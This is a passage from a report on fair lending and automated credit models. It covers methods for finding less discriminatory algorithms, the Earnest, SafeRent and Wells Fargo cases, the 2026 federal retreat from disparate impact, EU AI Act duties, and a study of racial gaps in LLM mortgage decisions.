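The search's success also does not show that the ratings were faulty. It could have worked just as well if the ratings were accurate and the groups really differed in stability, provided cash flow was an adequate substitute.

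### Removing one input at a time

The oldest search method is drop-one analysis. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, and measures the new accuracy and gap. It then puts the input back and does the same with the next one. A model with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 retrainings, and testing every pair would take 499,500.

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested this approach against newer ones. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained baseline credit models and asked technology companies to make them fairer. Two proposals were to drop the inputs most closely related to the gap, another gave some training records more weight than others, and three relied on automated searches. The researchers then measured each proposal's accuracy and fairness on new data, including a set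 with a different mix of applicants.

Dropping the inputs did not significantly improve fairness and significantly reduced accuracy. The automated methods did better on both sets of data, though FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* adds that none was best for every model and fairness measure. The companies had dropped only a few inputs each, so a different choice might have worked. But the study weakens the assumption that a lender can fix a gap by finding and deleting the inputs behind it. A likely reason is that credit inputs overlap. If a lender removes the number of years since someone's first loan, the age of their oldest card supplies much of the same information.

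Drop-one could be more useful against a flawed base model if that model's output enters as a single input. Removing the stability rating in the example would remove the whole half-point penalty. It would also show that part of the gap passes through the rating, which is a first step in tracing the gap. But the lender would lose whatever the rating correctly captured about the business.

The method would be far less useful if the base model supplied an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarise a text. No single number has a plain meaning, and a flaw could be spread across many of them. The lender would have much the same problem as the car lenders with a thousand inputs, except that the variables would not have names a reviewer could read.

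### Retraining with different settings

A lender can also keep the same inputs and train the model many times. Training involves chance, for example in which records the model learns from and in what order, so each run produces a slightly different model. The lender can also vary the hyperparameters. It then discards the models that are not accurate enough and picks the one with the smallest gap from the rest.

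In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) studied how long a lender should keep searching for a less discriminatory model. They trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages, for about $165 in computing costs. Among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average.

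A lender doesn't know in advance how much more it could gain, so the researchers derived an upper limit that it can calculate as it goes:

expected gain from one more model ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Here, u is the smallest gap so far, t is the number of models trained, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a smallest gap of five percentage points and a δ of 5%, the limit is about 0.56 points after 61 models and 0.09 points after 501. The lender stops when the limit falls below the smallest gain that would justify the cost of training another model. It can then show a court or regulator that more retraining would probably have achieved little.

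Real lenders may have less room for improvement. Each model in the study learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records, while a lender may have millions. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less.

The model chosen as the fairest of many may also have looked fairest only by luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested this by choosing the fairest of up to 100 retrained models on one set of data and measuring it on another. With census data on income, the chosen model's gap between groups was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. With a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, where the gap was already tiny, the chosen model showed no significant improvement. It was still the fairest of the 100 on new data in 30% to 73% of the income trials and in fewer than 2% of the German ones.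 A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer.

In the stability example, each retrained model would receive the same faulty ratings. Some would rely on them less, and the lender could choose one of those. But the stopping rule covers only the training procedure the lender chose to repeat. It could correctly show that more retraining is pointless even if a small change to the base model's prompt would have removed the flaw.

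The lender could include the prompt in the search. Hays and colleagues suggest that their rule would also work for choosing the best of many randomly sampled prompts. Each new prompt would require running the base model again on every application in the training data, which would cost far more than retraining a small scoring model.

### Making the gap part of training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. Some debiasing tools change that goal to

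prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much the gap matters. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. Raising it step by step produces a menu of models with smaller gaps and, usually, larger errors. In the FinRegLab tests, the research team's own tool worked this way and used the SMD as its measure of the gap. Another tool combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's output, and the first model is trained to predict default while making that guess harder.

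These tools need to know or estimate each applicant's group during training, but not when the lender makes decisions. Many lenders fear that even using this information in training would count as disparate treatment. In an interview study by Black and colleagues, one person who works with lenders said that regulators "haven't fully signed off on" many of these methods. Yet the CFPB's examiners used automated debiasing themselves.

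Of the methods so far, this one has the best chance of correcting a flaw in a base model's output. For example, the base model might give low ratings to businesses with short descriptions, and Black owners might write shorter ones. If the lender adds description length as an input, its own model can learn to offset the low ratings. But the lender needs repayment records from enough of the affected businesses, and it may have refused loans to many of them.

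Training cannot restore information that the base model has discarded. If the base model gives a rating of 5 to every business whose description it cannot interpret, the lender's model cannot distinguish the strong businesses in that group from the weak ones without the original descriptions or other data about them.

An offset also works only while the flaw stays the same. If the lender's model has learned to add a point for short descriptions and the supplier then fixes the base model, businesses with short descriptions will score one point too high.

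### Searching for the fairest possible model

The methods above can find a fairer model, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can do both. It covers linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve applicants whose total is high enough. The method looks for the weights that

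- minimise the gap between groups in wrongful refusals, meaning the share of good applicants whom the model refuses
- without wrongly refusing a larger share of good applicants overall than the existing model does
- and without approving a larger share of the people who would default.

The program uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether the model misclassifies each applicant. A solver then searches the possible combinations, ruling out whole families of models once it can show that none would beat the best found so far. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap for any linear model. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that its model is the fairest linear model possible on that data.

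The researchers ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of existing model and three scenarios, such as a lender tightening its standards. They found a model with a smaller gap in every audit, and in 14 they proved within the one-hour limit that it was the best possible. On new data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18.

The most striking result came from credit data published by FICO, the credit scoring company. The two groups were people with short credit files and everyone else. File length is not a protected characteristic, but lenders use it in internal audits because it tends to affect protected groups.

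| FICO data | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in wrongful refusals, data used for the search | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Gap in wrongful refusals, new data | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Good applicants refused, new data | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Defaulters approved, new data | 11.6% | 12.6% |

On new data, the alternative kept its smaller gap but was about one percentage point worse on both kinds of error, although the search had required it to be no worse on either. The problem was more severe with the FICO and German credit data. In all 12 audits on those datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on new data than the existing model did. In one German audit, where the search had used data on only about 200 people, the share rose from 34.4% to 62.3%, which no lender would accept.

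Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem. A plaintiff could write a rule that approves exactly the past applicants who repaid, and approves everyone in a later set of applications. The rule has perfect accuracy on the first set and no gap in approval rates on the second, but it is useless to a lender. They conclude that measurements on existing data cannot by themselves establish an LDA. A court would also have to judge whether the model could reasonably be expected to work on new applicants.

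They are more sceptical of the claim that accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict. If groups repay at different rates, a perfect model has to approve them at different rates, but the conflict begins only at very high accuracy. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants it approves, minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ here is the relative cost of approving defaulters. Equal approval rates need not reduce usefulness unless the existing model scores above

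1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and default, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, with the higher one first.

For two groups of 1,000 people, of whom 90% and 80% would repay, and with λ set to 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000 ÷ 1,700) × 0.1, or about 0.94. On the same scale, the existing FICO model in the table scores about 0.37 on new data. Its mistakes leave plenty of room, in principle, to narrow a gap without losing accuracy. But the formula assumes advance knowledge of who will repay, so it doesn't guarantee that a lender could find such a model from the inputs it has. The same paper proves that finding the fairest model can be computationally impractical, although a lender with full information could efficiently find one that comes close.

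Both papers assume that the training data is fixed. Gillis and colleagues note that a proof that no alternative exists applies only to the type of model searched, and that using other inputs or predicting a different outcome might produce an alternative. In the stability example, the solver would treat the ratings as given, so the lender could end up with a mathematical proof that no linear model is fairer even though the ratings caused the entire gap.

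In their 2024 article on a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models, Black and colleagues recommend trying different choices at every stage of development, including how the developer defines the problem and collects and prepares data. If the duty followed that recommendation, a lender would also have to try different prompts and base models.

### If the base model makes the decision

These methods do little for a lender whose base model reads the whole application and returns a decision, because the lender has no separate scoring model to retrain. The lender could instead try other prompts, move the approval cut-off if the model gives a score, fine-tune the model if the supplier allows it, or switch to a different model.

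An applicant who sues would have even fewer options. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical hiring tool built on large language and video models. Under US employment law, the person suing has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Training a comparable model would cost too much, and the developer could refuse to share its data or model by claiming trade secrecy. If the employer bought the tool, the developer may not even be a party to the case.

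They propose estimating whether a fairer model is possible before anyone builds one. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the data and measures the best accuracy they can reach at each size of gap. A formula then extends the results to a model as large as the one in dispute. If the disputed model has a much larger gap than the formula predicts for its accuracy, a fairer one should be possible.

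Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on synthetic data. It also requires a sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data the developer used, which a lender renting a base model may not have. The formula may not apply to base models, because they learn mostly from general text, whereas the small models learn the decision itself from examples.

### How lenders search in practice

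Most lenders seem to use the simplest method, drop-one. Most participants in the interviews by Black and colleagues named it as their main way of reducing a gap, and a former regulator said that changing variables "tends to be as far as companies go". Many participants thought drop-one no longer worked for complex models. A few described far more thorough searches, in which the firm builds thousands of models and picks the fairest one that performs within 1 or 2% of the original. The study did not include smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their own firms generously.

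Other firms accept no loss of accuracy, which rules out many alternatives. One participant described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common performance measure because the existing model scored 0.50. The participant pointed out that firms may let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to reduce a gap. Business executives usually make the final choice, and they can reject the fair lending team's advice and accept the legal risk.

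Many firms also keep the people who build models away from data on applicants' race and sex, so that the data doesn't influence the model. Some builders cannot see the test results either. One engineer said builders would be told to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another firm gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's group, but limits how often they can use it so that they can't work out applicants' groups by trial and error.

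This separation would make a base model's flaw harder to trace. The builders know which inputs come from the base model and how they wrote the prompt, while the testers know which group is doing worse. Someone would need to know all of this to suspect the stability rating.

A flawed input might also escape review. Firms decide how closely to test a model partly by how directly it affects customers, so a base model that only reads documents for a scoring model could get a lighter check. Reviewers also ask whether each input has an obvious connection to creditworthiness, and income would pass that check even if a base model had misread it. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit or application data, because it isn't sure what it would change. If a base model misread incomes there, the bank might not run an outcome test that could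 reveal the gap.

Participants said regulators were the main reason their firms tested models and searched for less discriminatory ones. One engineer said many firms want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator, which is different from wanting to find a better model. A lawyer at another institution said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the firm searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid a lawsuit.

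## Lawsuits over bought-in scores and the 2026 change in federal rules

If lenders test mainly because someone might force them to, it matters who has that power and whether it extends to the lenders' suppliers. Besides bank examiners, the pressure comes from state investigations and private lawsuits, which can force a company to hand over records it would never publish. The main recent examples involve the student lender Earnest, the tenant-screening company SafeRent and the bank Wells Fargo. None is known to involve a base model. The Earnest and SafeRent cases ended in settlements, in which the company pays and changes its practices but no court rules on whether the accusations were true.

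### Earnest: a model copied from an earlier one

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office used the state's consumer protection law to investigate Earnest's use of automated models to approve and price loans. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the result. The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement both sides signed, sets out the office's allegations.

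Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default. Two applicants with the same income and repayment record could get different scores because former students of their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. The agreement gives no approval rates or sample sizes, so outsiders cannot judge how large the gap was.

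The office also alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans at least partly to replicate decisions made under the refinancing model. This resembles an inherited flaw more closely than anything else in the three cases. A model trained to copy old decisions can reproduce their pattern even without the input that caused it. If the old model marked down graduates of certain colleges, the new one could learn to do the same from a college's rank, which Earnest's models also used. An outcome test of the new model might have found a gap in outcomes, but tracing it to the old model would have required records of how Earnest built both.

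According to the attorney general, Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met its fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certification. Refused applicants would also have struggled to notice a problem, because employees chose the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that at various times left out some of the education variables. An applicant marked down because of a college's default rate might have received a different explanation.

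Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. It agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and college rank, to test its models every year, and to identify events, such as a model update, that would require extra tests. It must also keep an inventory of its lending models that includes the algorithms and data used to train each one.

A lender using a base model would struggle to comply with that last term. The agreement defines a model as any algorithmic tool that Earnest uses for automated lending decisions, which seems to include tools it buys. A lender would rarely have a full list of the data used to train a base model, so it would have to persuade the supplier to disclose more or the state to accept an incomplete list.

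### SafeRent: a score bought by landlords

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score from 200 to 800 that predicts how well an applicant will keep to a lease. Each landlord chooses a minimum score, and the software returns a decision to accept, decline or accept with conditions. In the lawsuit *Louis v. SafeRent*, the plaintiffs alleged that landlords could not change the algorithm and did not know how it calculated the score when they set their minimums. Judge Angel Kelley summarised these claims in a ruling on whether the case could go ahead (Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*).

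Mary Louis, a Black woman, had a public housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. A Massachusetts management company rejected her because of her score. She offered references from her landlord and employer, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

In their *Amended Complaint* (2022), Louis, another tenant and a local nonprofit alleged that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the vouchers, which guarantee landlords part of the rent. On their account, the flaw was already in the credit records that SafeRent's algorithm used to produce scores for landlords, because past inequality had lowered many Black and Hispanic people's credit scores.

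The plaintiffs had no figures on SafeRent's scores or on landlords' decisions by race. They offered national statistics on credit scores from October 2021.

| | Black consumers | Hispanic consumers | White consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median credit score | 612 | 661 | 725 |
| Share with a subprime score | 45.1% | 31.5% | 18.3% |

If a landlord refused everyone with a subprime score and accepted everyone else, these shares would give an AIR of 0.67 for Black applicants and 0.84 for Hispanic applicants. But SafeRent's score also used other information, such as eviction records. And the plaintiffs were suing on behalf of voucher holders, who all have low incomes, so the gap in credit scores among them could be smaller than the gap among all consumers.

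SafeRent and the management company made similar objections, arguing that the complaint contained no data on housing outcomes and that credit history was only one part of the score. But Kelley found the statistics sufficient at that stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. She reasoned that if lower credit scores make refusal more likely and some groups have lower scores, a policy that relies on those scores will affect the groups differently. She let the case continue but did not find that SafeRent's product had discriminated.

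SafeRent settled in March 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), it agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including as much as $1.1 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the deal that November, and its *Final Approval Order* (2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence that the allegations were true. Neither document analyzes the algorithm or the scores it gave to different groups.

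For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords its score for an applicant it knows is using a voucher, unless an outside body has found the score valid for voucher holders. By default, that body is the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. Landlords who order the standard score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. This remedy is unusual because someone must validate the supplier's product before the supplier can sell it for a particular use.

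But under the settlement, SafeRent can still pass on a credit score from another company, such as FICO, if it labels the source. A landlord could therefore reject a voucher holder because of the same credit history that the plaintiffs had complained about.

### When the law reaches a supplier

SafeRent's main defence was that landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Kelley rejected this defence. The Fair Housing Act forbids conduct that makes housing "unavailable" because of race, and she held that this wording concerns a company's conduct, not its type. The plaintiffs had plausibly claimed that SafeRent effectively controlled the decision, because it alone determined how the scores were calculated. The Justice Department had supported this reading of the Act, according to its *Louis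 et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*.

The ruling also relied on a Massachusetts law that covers anyone who aids or abets housing discrimination. Such laws could matter for suppliers of AI models because they can apply even when the supplier did not make the decision.

Six days earlier, a federal court in Connecticut had reached a different result in a case against the same company, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. In 2019 that court had also held that a screening company could be liable under the Fair Housing Act, but after a trial it found the plaintiffs had not proved that CoreLogic denied anyone housing or made it unavailable. Kelley noted that the case involved a different part of the company's screening service, and that the Connecticut court had heard evidence while she was judging only a complaint. The rulings suggest that a supplier can be liable for housing discrimination,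 but that plaintiffs must eventually prove how much it influenced the decision.

Plaintiffs would have a harder time under lending law. ECOA makes it unlawful for "any creditor" to discriminate, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, extends the term to those who regularly take part in credit decisions, but a company that only sells a score can argue that its customers make the decisions. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans is also narrower than the one Kelley applied. It covers only companies whose business includes real estate lending and related transactions, so her reasoning might not protect a mortgage applicant whose lender bought a flawed score. The Act does not cover credit cards or ordinary car loans.

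A company that trains a base model is further removed from the decision than SafeRent was. SafeRent designed and advertised its score for choosing tenants, and it returned a recommendation on each applicant. The base model company may not know that a customer is using its model to decide on loans. A software vendor that turns the model into a credit tool looks more like SafeRent, especially if lenders cannot change how the tool works. But the vendor may know little more than the lender does about how the base model was trained.

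### Wells Fargo: a large gap without a proven cause

In 2020, Wells Fargo approved 47% of Black homeowners who applied to refinance their mortgages and 72% of white homeowners, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision*. That is an AIR of 0.65, far below both usual thresholds. The bank did not dispute the figures but said "legitimate, credit-related factors" explained them.

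Borrowers sued the bank over its mortgage decisions from 2018 to 2022, alleging that its underwriting technology had led it to wrongly refuse Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants or charge them higher rates. The suit focused on the Enhanced Credit Score, the bank's own model, which used credit bureau data among other inputs.

The plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue as a class, which would have combined hundreds of thousands of loan decisions in one case. Part of their proposal concerned applicants whom an automated system had approved but the bank then refused. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification*, the system could be the bank's own score or an outside one, such as those of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The plaintiffs meant to show that these applicants were creditworthy. But if the Enhanced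 Credit Score had approved an applicant, a later step must have caused the refusal, and that step could differ from one applicant to the next.

In August 2025, Judge James Donato refused to let the Wells Fargo applicants sue as a class. He found that they had not connected the Enhanced Credit Score to statistically significant gaps in approval rates, according to National Mortgage News' *Judge nixes class action bid in Wells Fargo redlining case*. He wrote that the case lacked "some glue holding the alleged reasons for all those decisions together". The applicants can still sue individually, according to Banking Dive, but few people would pay for statistical experts to contest a single mortgage refusal.

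Donato did not decide whether Wells Fargo had discriminated. His ruling shows why tracing a flaw to its cause can matter in court, even though a lender can often fix the flaw without doing so. A gap in the bank's overall approvals was easy to find in public data, but to sue as a group, the applicants needed evidence that something common to their cases had caused the gap.

A base model could make that easier or harder to prove. If one model with one prompt made every decision, the applicants could point to it as an obvious common cause. If the model only wrote summaries for loan officers, the bank could argue that each officer used them differently. In either case, the applicants would probably need the bank's records of the model's output, and perhaps the supplier's help to run the same version again.

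### The CFPB's new rule

These cases rested largely on disparate impact, meaning liability for unintended gaps in outcomes between groups. The CFPB has since removed it from Regulation B, which had recognised an "effects test" since 1977 and now states that ECOA does not provide for one. The CFPB published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July.

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The agency reads this phrase as referring to the reason for a decision, not its effect. It argues that the earlier interpretation relied on what Congress had said while debating the law and had no support in the text. It also warns that lenders afraid of liability might balance their approvals by race, which could conflict with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

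The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. It points out that regulators and courts had accepted disparate impact under ECOA for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the law several times without removing it. A Senate report from the 1970s also shows that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already recognised disparate impact.

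The main question is how much weight to give ECOA's text compared with this history. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because the act's phrase "otherwise make unavailable" describes a result. ECOA has no such phrase, which helps the CFPB. But the Court also considered the housing law's purpose and Congress's acceptance of earlier court decisions, and NCLC can make similar arguments about ECOA. Judges will have to decide for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

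The rule also narrows what counts as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The official commentary now covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Relman Colfax did not require intent when it looked for proxies in Upstart's model.

This change could matter more for base models than for older ones. Suppose a language model gives lower ratings to applicants with names common among Black Americans. The lender never chose race as a factor, and may not know that the model responds to names. Under the new wording, the lender could argue that it did not intend to discriminate. That argument would be weaker if the lender had run a paired-application test, found the difference and kept using the model. Some lenders might therefore decide it is safer not to test.

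### The challenges in court

Opponents have filed at least two lawsuits. In the first, the National Fair Housing Alliance asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the rule. Its lawyers, who include Relman Colfax, argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the agency did not properly analyse the costs or answer the public's comments. The agency had allowed 32 days for comments and received more than 60,000, but made few changes. NCLC notes that the suit does not ask for a temporary halt, so the rule stays in effect while the court considers the case.

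The second suit began on 29 October 2026 in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts. NCLC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund represent them. They are challenging the changes on disparate impact, new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit.

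Even if both suits fail, a borrower could bring a disparate impact claim under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's interpretation, because only the courts can settle what the statute covers. The agency's rule does make such a claim riskier.

### Who can still act on an unintended gap

In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The CFPB's change is part of the wider federal retreat that followed.

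| Who | Can they act on an unintended gap in lending? |
|---|---|
| CFPB | Not under its own rule, since July 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No, under a policy adopted in August 2026 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | No, its examiners have looked only for disparate treatment since August 2025 |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | The Fair Housing Act allows it, but HUD proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation in January 2026 |
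| State attorneys general and regulators | Yes, where state law allows it |
| Private plaintiffs | Yes for home loans; for other credit, under some state laws, or under ECOA if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

The FDIC, which supervises many smaller banks, deleted every reference to disparate impact from its examination manual, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). An examiner following that manual would have no reason to ask whether a bank had searched for a less discriminatory model, a question the CFPB's examiners raised at card lenders.

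The FTC gives its reasons in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. It argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so a company can protect itself only by balancing outcomes by race. It also criticises BISG, which estimates race from surnames and addresses, as one of several "dodgy statistical methodologies". But BISG's errors can also hide a real gap, so they are not evidence that a measured gap is imaginary. The FTC will still bring disparate treatment cases under ECOA. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC has also loosened the compliance duties in three earlier settlements based on disparate impact.

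HUD's proposal would not remove disparate impact from the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has held that the statute itself covers it. But given its current priorities, HUD is unlikely to press lenders to test. It is investigating Wells Fargo's programmes to expand home ownership among households of color, which is separate from the mortgage lawsuit. Several states objected to that investigation in November 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026).

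States are now the main public enforcers. In the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026, fourteen attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, said they would keep enforcing laws against unjustified disparate impact, including in lending. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of their duties under state law on the day the CFPB published its rule. California's legislature has passed a bill to expand the state's enforcement, as Place reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (2026).

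A state can investigate a lender based elsewhere if the lender has customers in the state, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, which is based in California. But the Earnest agreement shows a weakness in relying on states. The attorney general alleged that using the cohort default rate violated ECOA and therefore also violated state law. If courts accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, that argument fails. The office would then have to rely on its second argument, that the practice was unfair under state law regardless of ECOA.

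States also have limited power over national banks, which include most of the largest lenders. In a 2009 case that began with a New York fair lending investigation, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state law but cannot demand its records through an administrative investigation. A state would therefore need enough evidence to sue before it could see how the bank's model worked, whereas federal examiners can ask to see the model without suspecting wrongdoing.

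### What bank regulators expect of bought-in models

Separately from fair lending law, bank regulators have long published guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the best-known version in 2011. They asked banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built. A bank was supposed to have the supplier provide evidence of how it had designed and tested the model. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on testing how the outputs responded to different inputs.

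Regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version excludes generative AI. It covers a conventional scoring model but not a language model that might supply one of the scoring model's inputs. For the language model, a bank must rely on general principles of risk management and on 2023 guidance about suppliers of all kinds. Under that guidance, a bank remains responsible for work it outsources, and should investigate a supplier before signing a contract and monitor it afterwards. The guidance does not require the developer of a base model to reveal its training data or let the bank inspect the model.

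In the payslip example, a bank following these principles might well check the language model's readings against the original documents, because misread incomes lead to bad loans. But it could run that check on all applicants together and never compare error rates between groups. Lenders that are not banks generally do not have to follow the guidance.

### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties directly on suppliers and treats a credit tool differently from the base model inside it. The Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except those used to detect fraud. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must examine the training and test data for possible biases, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender must assess how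 the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and then monitor it in use.

A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the content used to train the model, and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these duties specifically requires testing how the model treats loan applicants. That task falls to whoever turns the model into a credit tool, who has to rely on the information the model's maker provides.

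The two sets of duties also start at different times. Those for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The duties for credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Until then, a European lender can expect some documentation from a base model's supplier, but the Act does not require anyone to check the finished credit tool for bias.

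## A mortgage experiment in which language models treated Black applicants worse

No law required anyone to check base models for racial bias in lending, but Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) did so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They asked language models to decide on mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. Unlike the models in the earlier cases, these were base models, and the researchers did not train them in lending.

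### How the experiment worked

The researchers drew 1,000 real applications from the 2022 records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. All were for conventional 30-year loans on the applicant's main home. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with scores of 640 (fair), 715 and 790 (very good). They then labelled one copy of each version as coming from a Black applicant and another as coming from a white applicant. In April 2024 they sent all 6,000 applications to GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model.

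The prompt listed facts such as the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state, along with race. It asked whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. The researchers then estimated

answer = a × credit score + b × Black + a constant for each real application + error

once for approvals and once for rates. Because each real application has its own constant, b measures the difference between the Black and white versions of the same application.

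### The gaps in approvals and prices

GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of those labelled Black, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. It also recommended interest rates 0.35 points higher for Black applicants.

The researchers converted these gaps into credit-score points by dividing them by the effect of credit score. Raising the score by 61 points, one standard deviation in the experiment, increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points. Being labelled Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval as much as lowering their credit score by about 120 points. For interest rates, the label had the same effect as lowering the score by about 30 points.

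The 120-point figure is large partly because credit scores had little effect on this model's approvals. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a much larger approval gap, 32 percentage points, but that was equivalent to about 67 credit-score points because credit scores affected its approvals more. Across the eight models tested, the average equivalent was about 52 points for approvals and 22 for interest rates.

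The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and its interest rate gap was 0.47 percentage points. On an average loan of $334,000, that rate gap would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

A lender using the usual AIR thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 might have missed the approval gap, because the AIR was 0.91. But the estimates imply an AIR of about 0.85 for applicants with a credit score of 640 and 0.97 for those with 790, so a lender's result would depend on its applicants' credit scores. The price gap was easier to catch, with an SMD of about 0.35, just over the threshold of 0.30 that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. However, the model quoted rates even for applications it rejected, and a real lender would leave those rates out of a price comparison.

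The same test on other models gave very different results.

| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | AIR | Extra interest for Black applicants (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
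| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.91 | 0.35 |

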